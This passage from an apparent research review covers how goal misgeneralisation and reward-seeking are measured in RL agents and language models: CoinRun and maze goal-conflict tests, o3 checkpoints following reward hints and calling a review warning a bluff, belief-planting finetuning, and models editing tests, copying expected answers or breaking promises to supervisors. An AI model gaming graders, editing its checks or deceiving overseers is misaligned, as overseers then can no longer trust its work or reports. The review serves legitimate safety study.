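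SkillHorizon contains an example of how grouping runs by something their own behaviour influenced can mislead. Its software summarises an agent's history when the history gets too long. Runs with at least one summary completed 71.3% of their component goals, compared with 37.0% for runs without any. This difference doesn't show that summaries helped, because an agent that gives up early never reaches the first one. Runs with summaries averaged 1,159 tool calls, and runs without them averaged 303.

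Matching checkpoints on a companion skill test is better than matching them on transfer because the agent is told what to aim for, which makes its score depend much less on its own goals. However, the matched checkpoints can still differ in anything that affects both skill and goals, such as a lucky random seed or the length of training.

It is hard to match agents on both skill and length of training. In the earlier example of learning curves, the copy trained on 4 environments reached 49% after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the copy trained on 64 reached it after about 3,600. Matching them at that level would mean comparing a nearly finished agent with one whose choices may still be changing. They couldn't be matched above 50%, because the copy trained on 4 environments never scored that high.

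Matching can still help answer the narrower question of whether agents of equal measured skill make different choices after training on different numbers of environments. It works best when there are many runs for each number of environments and the groups' skill scores overlap widely, so that the matched checkpoints are typical of their groups. Researchers should also repeat the comparison at several skill levels and report the unmatched results. If the difference in choices appears at only one skill level, or reverses when they match on a different skill test, the matching may have produced it.

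## Goal-conflict tests in simulated mazes and games

After estimating each agent's skill, the experimenters can run a goal-conflict test to investigate its goals. They choose two outcomes that went together throughout training, such as reaching a coin and reaching the end of a level, and build new levels that put them in different places. They run every agent on the same levels and count how often it reaches each outcome first, or neither before time runs out. If an agent often reaches neither, that suggests it has lost skill in the new levels, so its other attempts are weaker evidence of its goal. The experimenters also repeat the training with different random seeds, because one agent's preference may be due to chance.

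The counts need a correction for accidents, since an agent heading for one object sometimes runs into the other. Researchers can measure the accident rate by making one object invisible and counting how often the agent touches it anyway. If that happens in 20% of attempts, an agent that cares only about the visible object will reach it first about 80% of the time. A measured rate of 74% would be 90% of the way from no interest (20%) to full preference (80%), since (74 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.9.

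### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a test of skill. In this original version, a character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, only the coin earns reward, and a level lasts at most 1,000 steps. An agent that aims to run right therefore behaves the same way as one that aims to fetch the coin.

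Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to show explicitly for the first time that an agent can keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere reachable. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues reported the same behaviour across ten random seeds in the 2022 version of the work.

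The researchers separated two kinds of failure. In a failure of skill, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end. In a failure of goal, it misses the coin and reaches the end. In a set of slides, Langosco and colleagues show a failure of skill in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

Koch and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Goal failures became less common as this share rose, and most of the improvement came with the first 2%. The papers plot the failure rates but don't give the numbers. One commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, read the chart as showing that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels cut goal failures to a third. The commenter also noticed that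 skill failures became more frequent. They suggested that a few randomly placed coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it has learned what to do instead.

A rise in skill failures can make goal failures look rarer. Suppose an agent gets the coin in 30% of attempts, reaches the end without it in 60%, and does neither in 10%. If the agent becomes less skilled and these figures change to 20%, 40% and 40%, goal failures have fallen by a third. But when the agent gets the coin or reaches the end, it still misses the coin two thirds of the time. For a loss of skill alone to cut goal failures to a third of their original rate, the agent would have to fail at two thirds of the levels it could previously finish. Reporting all three outcomes on the same test levels avoids this problem. The 2022 chart takes skill failures from the training levels and goal failures from the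 test levels.

The chart also includes a baseline for a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Even the agents that never trained with a randomly placed coin missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

These results fit either "run right" or "reach the end wall" as a description of what the agents pursued. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues distinguished the two with another conflict test, in which the agent could pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The agent's network also produces an estimate of future reward, which is used in training but not to choose actions. That estimate was highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. An agent's internal estimate of value can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

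The two outcomes do not have to coincide perfectly in training. In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

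### The diversity that changed the goal

Agents trained on thousands of different CoinRun layouts kept running to the right until some of the levels placed the coin away from the end. With the usual 100,000 levels, randomising the coin's position in 2% of them changes about 2,000 levels. These levels broke the correlation between the coin and the end of the level. Adding 63 unrelated games would leave that correlation intact, however much it improved the agents' general skill.

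*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this distinction precise. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every best policy for the stand-in goal, such as reaching the end, is also a best policy for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some best policy for the stand-in goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing and scores between 0 and 1. Suppose training guarantees only a policy within ε of the best average score. The paper proves that if

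α ≤ ε,

then some policy meets that standard, pursues the stand-in goal perfectly in deployment, and loses more than βC there. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best score, a policy that always runs right could pass. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it would lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but not how often training will produce one.

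The paper also proves that an agent cannot keep a wrong goal if an adversary picks the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short, and training brings the agent's worst shortfall close to the minimum. The proof assumes that developers can train on the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

Whether agents keep a stand-in goal may depend on how much reward they lose by following it, as well as how often it fails. In a maze version of the experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agents got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is a few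 squares away. In contrast, an agent that always runs right can miss a randomly placed coin entirely.

Diversity experiments have a confound: larger training sets are more likely to include an environment that separates the intended outcome from a common stand-in. Suppose 2% of the environments in a pool do this. A random training set of one environment has a 2% chance of including such an environment, while a set of 64 has a 73% chance. The copy trained on 64 environments might then favour the intended outcome because of a single environment, and the result would be wrongly attributed to the diversity of the whole set. The experimenters should identify the distinguishing environments in advance and either exclude them or keep their share the same at every diversity level.

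### The same training with different seeds

Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This looked like a preference for colour over shape, but *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that the program shrank each image before the agent received it. The shrinking made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent could not have seen the red line.

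Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test with 5 × 5 mazes, clearly visible objects in pure colours, and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the other. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent attempted the same 1,000 new mazes. A typical trained agent reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Agents still stepped on an object about 20% of the time when it was invisible, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference.

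Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and were just as skilful. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and their skill was again mostly intact. These differences are too large to be test noise, because 1,000 attempts per agent give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

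The agents' apparent preference for shape depended largely on colour. They received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would therefore also pursue a green line. To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Some results remain unexplained, such as why agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

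The experimenters set up a choice between colour and shape, but many agents were using a feature that neither label described. The same could happen in a test between "the intended outcome" and "reward". A consistent choice shows which option the agent favoured, but further tests are needed to find out which feature of that option mattered.

Training with different random seeds can also produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. If that rate holds, training with five seeds gives about a 1% chance of getting at least one such agent, and training with 100 seeds gives about an 18% chance.

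Differences between seeds can distort a diversity experiment more when they are common. If the seed alone determines which of two goals an agent favours, and each goal is equally likely, an agent trained on 1 environment and an agent trained on 64 will appear to have different goals half the time. With three agents at each level, there is still a 3% chance that all three at one level favour one goal and all three at the other level favour its rival.

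### Goals learned in sequence

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied how an agent's training history shapes its preferences. Their agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes, which they received as images. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. The goal was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring.

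They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This produced the 108 agents in the main analysis. Adding agents that trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze brought the total to 298.

For the tests, they added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent attempted 100 mazes with every pair, or 27,600 attempts in all. The researchers summarised the choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted chance that the agent reaches A rather than B is

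P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Reaching neither object counts as a third outcome with a score fixed at zero, so a negative score for an object means that the agent is more likely to reach neither than to reach that object.

The success rate of about 90% given earlier (89.73%) comes from fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest. It is an average over all 298 agents and excludes pairs where the two rates were within 10 percentage points. The 108 agents in the main analysis had never trained with more than one object in a maze, while the others had trained with an irrelevant second object. Neither group's training required consistent choices within unfamiliar pairs.

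Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. But colour mattered more in the colour-versus-shape study, so the balance probably depends on details such as the objects' size and surroundings.

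Goals from the first training stage persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Each training sequence used only one seed, so these individual cases could partly reflect luck, but averages over many sequences showed the same patterns.

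### Predicting preferences from training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list of features, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The value of an object is

v = φ · S w,

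where the matrix S describes how readily agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. The predicted chance of reaching the goal object, when it is the only object present, is σ(v). The simulated training increases

J = σ(v) + τ·h(σ(v)),

where h is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when the chance is 50%, and τ sets how far the agent stays from perfect reliability. The slope of J with respect to w is

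(1 − τv) · σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ.

The last factor limits the change to a direction set by the goal's own features, and the first stops learning when v reaches 1/τ. Together, they explain why early goals persist and why a shared feature limits learning about a new one. As a simplified example, suppose agents learn all features equally well and never confuse them, all values start at zero, and learning stops when an object's value reaches 1.4.

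| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.70 because it is red. Training has to add only another 0.70, which red and cross share equally, so cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The second stage doesn't change diamond's value. Psychologists have a similar model of animal conditioning, in which an established cue blocks learning about a new one.

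The real model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. From the training history alone, it identified the favoured object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when the comparison left out attempts that reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that used only the last training goal scored 77.3%, and a version that ignored only the order of the goals scored 87.1%. The history beyond the last goal therefore mattered a good deal, but the order of the two stages added little on average. The model also worked on types of training it had not been fitted to. When it was fitted to agents with one training stage, its prediction error for agents with two stages was about half that of assigning equal chances to every outcome.

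The model predicts most of the agents' choices just by adding up the values of colours and shapes that went with reward in the past, without representing a drive to obtain reward.

### More features, more objects

Most of Brown and Young's agents ignored most objects. Agents trained on more distinct features pursued more objects, but every agent trained on three or four features had also trained twice as long as the agents trained in a single stage.

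Comparing only the 96 agents with two stages removes differences in training length, since they all trained for the same time. Eight trained on the same object twice and saw two distinct features, 40 trained on objects that shared one feature and saw three, and 48 trained on objects with nothing in common and saw four. The simplified model above predicts a clear difference between these groups. The last column adds up the values of all the features an agent has learned.

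| Distinct features | Agents | Agents trained only on black goals | Predicted total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 48 | 0 | 2.8 |

On this account, agents with more features pursue more objects because more of the test objects have something the agents learned to value. This does not require a single broader goal, and longer training by itself has no further effect once learning has stopped.

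Some of the apparent effect of variety could come from an imbalance in goal colour. Half of the agents with two features had trained only on black goals, compared with 30% of those with three features and none of those with four, and black was the colour that agents learned to value least. The group with two features is also small. Comparing agents that trained on the same number of black goals, with several seeds for each sequence, would give a cleaner result.

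A broad goal such as "go to any object" could also make an agent pursue more things. Green circles can help test this because they share neither colour nor shape with any training goal. If agents with four features pursued green circles much more than agents with two, that would favour the broad goal. If the increase came mainly from objects with familiar features, it would favour a larger collection of separate preferences. An average over all features combines both kinds of increase. The comparison would also have to account for the matrix S, since agents sometimes confuse new features with familiar ones.

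### Consistency beyond one kind of maze

An agent can have highly consistent Elo scores without any goal that extends beyond its mazes. If its network steers towards whichever object most resembles a red cross, it will rank every object by that resemblance, and its choices will fit a single set of scores almost perfectly. This is a local heuristic, and Brown and Young tested all 276 pairs in the same kind of maze.

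To test for a shared drive, experimenters could fit the scores in one environment and use them to predict choices in another. For example, they could put the same 24 objects in mazes and in a platform game like CoinRun. If the maze scores predicted choices in the platform game better for agents with more diverse training, those agents would have more unified preferences.

Even then, an agent that had learned to pursue red objects in both environments would pass. To test for a drive toward reward, the rewarded outcome has to look different in each environment, so that only a rule connects the two. A sign could show the rewarded object in the mazes, while a sound could indicate the rewarded door in the platform game. Both environments would also need trials where the indicated option conflicts with one that earned the agent reward in the past. An agent that follows the current rule in both,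 and in environments it did not train on, has learned something more general than a preference for particular colours and shapes. As with the sign-following agents in the two-by-two design, telling instruction-following from reward-seeking would still take trials in which they lead to different choices.

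## Goal-conflict tests in language models

The simplest way to give a language model a goal conflict is to describe it in the prompt. For example, the user asks for an even number, but a block of metadata indicates that odd numbers earn the reward.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a goal-conflict test on checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The test measures how often a model follows the hint and gives an odd number. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released version of o3, for every wording of the instruction tested.

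The models followed hints selectively. They did not follow the hint when the researchers renamed the reward field "cost" or "loss", but followed it increasingly often as training went on when the field was named "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in an obscure programming language, which it had to decode in its reasoning. It still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt described doing so as misaligned, or warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, its reasoning described the warning as a bluff.

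The result doesn't show why the model pursued the reward. A commenter on the post argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid such an obvious exploit, because it reveals misalignment. A reply pointed out that this model had not yet been trained to appear aligned, so it might have had no reason to hide its misalignment.

### Why conflicts in the prompt are unreliable

A model may act on its guess about a prompt's purpose rather than on the conflict the prompt describes. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a note about coding style to short Python tasks. According to the note, the grader preferred one style, and either users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Swapping the two preferences showed which party the model sided with.

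The test worked on models explicitly prompted to please one authority, and in it both the early and late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader. Which checkpoint did so more strongly varied with the note's position and the authority compared with the grader. With the note in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users was 56 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, while its advantage over leadership was 50 and 48. With the note in either of the two higher-priority parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint favoured the grader more. In five other tests that stated a conflict or left grading information within reach, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

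Results for gpt-5.5, a more recent OpenAI model, were even less stable. Adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose changed the grader's advantage over the two other authorities from 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5. One answer included the sentence "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint's longer speculation about tests distorted the comparison. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would weaken its response to any note. However, the researchers judge the prompt-based tests partly by whether the results match those of their other method, which found a clear increase in reward-seeking. If that method were flawed, the prompt-based results would be a reason to doubt that reward-seeking had increased at all.

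### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The other method is *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*. It removes the conflict from the prompt and puts it into the model's beliefs:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer for-loops, a longer way to do the same thing. They also describe a world with the two preferences reversed.
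2. A language model turns each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. Each world has about 9,200 documents, split equally between the two authorities. The documents never show an AI system acting on the preferences, because the model might then just imitate it.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on each world's documents, in the same way that models learn from ordinary text before they become assistants.
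4. Both copies attempt the same coding tasks. The prompts don't mention anyone's preferred style, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

Let R₁ be the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and R₂ the rate in the copy that believes the reverse. The two measures are

rate gap = R₁ − R₂

log-odds gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. If R₁ is 90% and R₂ is 30%, the rate gap is 60 percentage points and the log-odds gap is about 3.0. The log-odds gap gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where rates are close to their limits. Raising a rate from 95% to 99% adds 1.7 to its log-odds, compared with 0.4 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

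Instilling a single belief is not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write more of them to please users. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions, the model reasoned that leadership would want to comply, and adopted them. In these early experiments, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, add that the documents could also make comprehensions more common by mentioning them so often. Instilling opposed beliefs addresses both problems, because the model can't please both authorities and both copies read about both styles.

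The full experiment uses four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which serves as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. These make six pairs. The experiment also uses three style choices with no correct answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors.

A model that realised the documents were fictional could hide its preferences, just as it could if the conflict were in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model wondered whether the implanted information might be a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. A reader of their work asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training, so models have had no reason to suspect such documents.

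### Agents with planted goals

Højmark and colleagues built three agents from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to check that the gap reflects a model's goal. They planted a different goal in each: pleasing the grader, pleasing users, or pleasing OpenAI's leadership. For each agent, they prompted the original model to side with one authority in tasks where the authorities disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then rewrote the reasoning to present siding with that authority as the model's own aim, and trained the agent on the result.

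On short Python tasks, all three agents favoured the authority they had learned to please. On comprehensions, the grader-pleasing agent's rate was 81 points higher for the grader than for users. On three other sets of coding tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing agents again favoured their own authorities, but the user-pleasing agent slightly favoured the grader on all three.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the agent rather than the method. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and OpenAI trains its models to put company policy above user requests. They also describe this agent's goal as the most weakly learned. When asked directly, the agent named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the grader and leadership agents named theirs 99% and 94% of the time. Its behaviour before the document training fits that explanation less well. In 54 tasks with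 conflicting requests, it acted for users 72% of the time, while the other two agents acted for their own authorities 67% and 70% of the time.

The user-pleasing agent shifted towards users on all four sets of tasks compared with the original model. The method therefore detected the direction of the change from training, but on three sets its results were wrong about which authority the agent favoured overall. A diversity experiment should compare copies of the same model and treat the sign of any single gap with caution.

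The document training also weakened the goals that the test was meant to measure. The share of actions that matched an agent's planted goal fell from around 70% to between 37% and 46%, although agents still favoured the planted authority most. If diverse training produced a goal that was easier to disrupt, the test would underestimate it.

A separate check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to *reward-hack*, or score well without doing the intended task. Both had learned to edit the tests that graded their code. The table shows the rate gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions, averaged over the three pairs that include the grader.

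| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models adopted the grader's preferred style. The ordering also matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. But Kimi K2.5 is not an OpenAI model, and the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, so the two models' absolute gaps are hard to compare.

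Both models became more sensitive to the grader after training on coding tasks scored by unit tests, a fairly narrow range of environments. Exploitable graders can apparently strengthen reward-seeking without much diversity. An experiment that varies diversity therefore needs to keep the share of exploitable graders constant.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions of belief, which made 144 copies in all. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these added a safety dilemma, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

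Averaged over the 14 kinds of task, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward during training for all three pairs that included the grader. For each pair, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first was 1.000. For individual kinds of task, this probability exceeded 0.95 in 27 of the 42 combinations of task and grader pair, but was only 0.17 for the grader against users on coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas.

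These probabilities account for chance variation in the models' answers but not for differences between training runs, because each setting used only one finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rate of comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 86%, although the five document sets overlapped by more than 80%. Nobody repeated the o3 run, so there is no estimate of how much the trend would vary between runs.

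A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost while leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding job, but to get the necessary permission, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Rate gap | Log-odds gap |
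|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewarded completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise compared with before it read any documents, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. Both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before reading the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. The gap between the two versions was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

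### Could the later checkpoints just be more skilful?

A more capable model might learn more from the documents or recall them more often while it works. Either could widen the gap even if the model gave the grader no more weight than before. Højmark and colleagues checked these and several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints recall the documents more often during tasks | Keep only answers whose reasoning recalls a preference correctly and confuses none | The average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair, but few early answers remained |
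| They reason for longer | Compare answers with reasoning of similar length | The late checkpoint still favoured the grader more |
| They remember the facts more accurately | Ask directly which authority prefers what | Recall of the grader's preference was nearly perfect throughout, and recall of the other authority's was high with no trend |
| Log-odds exaggerate small changes near 0% or 100% | Use differences in raw rates | Same trend |
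| The researchers discarded garbled answers | Put them back | Same trend |
| Later checkpoints find documents about users or leadership less believable | Have the early and late checkpoints rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20 | Ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, with no sign that the grader's documents held up better |
| Better programmers associate code with graders | Add the ten tasks with safety dilemmas | The trend held, but nobody tested the grader against a rival closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide |

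Recall of the implanted preferences during tasks is the most serious concern. In the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten added tasks, the early checkpoint mentioned them about 1% of the time and the late one about 11%. The late checkpoint also matched preferences to authorities more accurately. In one task, 94% of its mentions were correct, compared with 63% for the early checkpoint.

Keeping only the answers with correct recall is a reasonable check, but it leaves at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any added task, and none on several. Training also affects recall, so selecting answers by it can create or hide a difference. The same problem applies to the checkpoints matched on transfer.

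The model's goal may also affect its recall. When asked what EU law prefers, the leadership-pleasing agent answered correctly only 27% of the time after reading documents that contrasted that preference with leadership's, but every time after reading the EU documents alone. In some answers, it recalled both preferences and still gave leadership's. Correcting for recall could therefore remove some of the reward-seeking that the test is meant to measure.

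### What the pairs without the grader add

Three of the six pairs leave out the grader, and their average gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little during training. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that the rise was specific to the grader rather than a general change in how the model responds to authorities.

A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Let b be the log-odds that the model uses comprehensions out of habit, g the weight it gives to the grader's preference, u the weight it gives to users' preference, and m how fully it applies its new beliefs to the task. For the copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions,

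logit(R₁) = b + m(g − u),

and for the copy with the reverse beliefs,

logit(R₂) = b − m(g − u).

The log-odds gap is therefore

Δ = 2m(g − u).

The habit b cancels out, but m still scales the gap. If g − u stays at 0.5 and m rises from 1 to 3, the gap grows from 1 to 3 even though the model's goals have not changed.

For a pair without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap is 2m(u − l), where l is the weight on leadership's preference. If u and l are equal, the gap is zero for any m. A control pair that starts near zero can therefore stay flat even if the model has become three times better at applying its beliefs. The flat pairs are evidence against other explanations, such as a general drift towards whichever authority the documents describe more vividly, but only weak evidence against a rise in m.

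A better control would be a pair whose gap is clearly above zero at the start. The closest available pair is users against EU law, since EU law should matter least. Its average gap probably grew, with an estimated probability of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for users against leadership. The growth was small compared with that of the grader pairs, so a general rise in m might explain some of the trend, but the experiment can't show how much.

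A companion skill test could estimate m directly. The experimenters would tell each copy to write in the style the grader prefers, without naming the style, then do the same for the style users prefer. A copy that had absorbed the documents well would produce the right style both times. If the late checkpoint did no better than the early one, a rise in m would be much less likely to explain the trend. But the instruction would cue the model to recall the documents, so the test would miss differences in how often each copy recalls them unprompted.

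The honesty experiment needs such a test even more, because the only conflict in its documents is between the grader and leadership. A rise in m from early to late training would also widen that gap, and the experiment has no pair without the grader for comparison.

### From training time to diversity

All four checkpoints come from different points in one training run. The experiment did not vary the number of environments, so its results are not evidence that diversity increases reward-seeking. Longer training in a single environment could have the same effect.

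To study the effect of diversity, researchers would apply the method to copies trained on different numbers of environments. Four diversity levels with five random draws at each would give 20 copies, and the full set of 36 finetunes per copy would total 720. A smaller version could use one style choice and two pairs, the grader against users and users against EU law, which would take four finetunes per copy, or 80 in all.

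A flat result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. Running the same procedure on agents with planted goals, built from the copies at each diversity level, would show whether it could have detected an effect. Most tasks in Højmark and colleagues' study were short, and the models recalled the documents less reliably in more complex settings.

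### When exploits transfer between domains

Researchers can also look for a shared drive by training a model to exploit one kind of grader and testing whether it exploits others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to find answers that a scoring model overrated, while avoiding a second model that tried to detect such exploits. Training only on code, where the exploits included hardcoding the expected outputs, raised a model's rate of *sycophancy* (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of code exploits from 4.2% to 28.3%.

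A drive to score well would explain transfer in both directions, but so would some kinds of damage to the model. For example, a model that had become less sure of its facts would also give up more correct answers under pressure. Comparison with a control model, trained for just as long on code tasks without exploits, would show how much of that increase comes from further training alone.

Training in all three of the study's domains (sycophancy, code exploits and a bias towards long answers) produced a sycophancy rate of 68.9% and a code exploit rate of 59.7%. The researchers conclude that experience with different exploits is cumulative. This does not test whether diversity increases transfer, because the combined training rewarded exploits in every domain they tested. To test that, they would need to train the model on two domains and test it on the third.

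*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting in which cheating is easy to identify. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target or making the test always pass. The researchers also check the expression against the original problem, and count an attempt as cheating if it passes the test but fails this check.

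The models first imitated about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to be cheats, and then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were cheats rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. For the third, the share rose from 3% after imitation to 17% after reinforcement learning.

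The form of cheating also changed. In the number game, the models had imitated cheats that included rewriting the test, and one of the three models used this cheat almost exclusively. On HumanEval, the models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that a disposition to exploit rewards generalised, rather than a particular technique. That is plausible, but the untrained models already cheated occasionally on HumanEval, so training may have made an existing fallback more common without creating a broad disposition.

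### Willingness to exploit and skill at exploiting

A model that exploits more graders after training may have become more willing to do so, or just better at finding exploits. Partly for this reason, Khalifa and colleagues count only solutions that pass the visible tests. If they counted every attempt, a model that failed all the tests would have a cheating rate of zero, no matter how willing it was to cheat.

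Their measure can still rise because a model has lost skill. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model solves 38 problems honestly and passes 2 by cheating, so 5% of its passing solutions are cheats. If it becomes worse at programming and solves only 8 honestly, the same 2 cheats make up 20%. This could have happened with these models, since some of them became worse at solving the number game as they learned to cheat. Reporting honest passes, cheats and failures separately, as in the CoinRun tests, would reveal the loss of skill.

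EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured models' skill at exploiting separately from their tendency to exploit without being asked. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit in coding problems, then tested them on 13 other types. One version of the test prompt asked the model to look for exploits, and the other did not.

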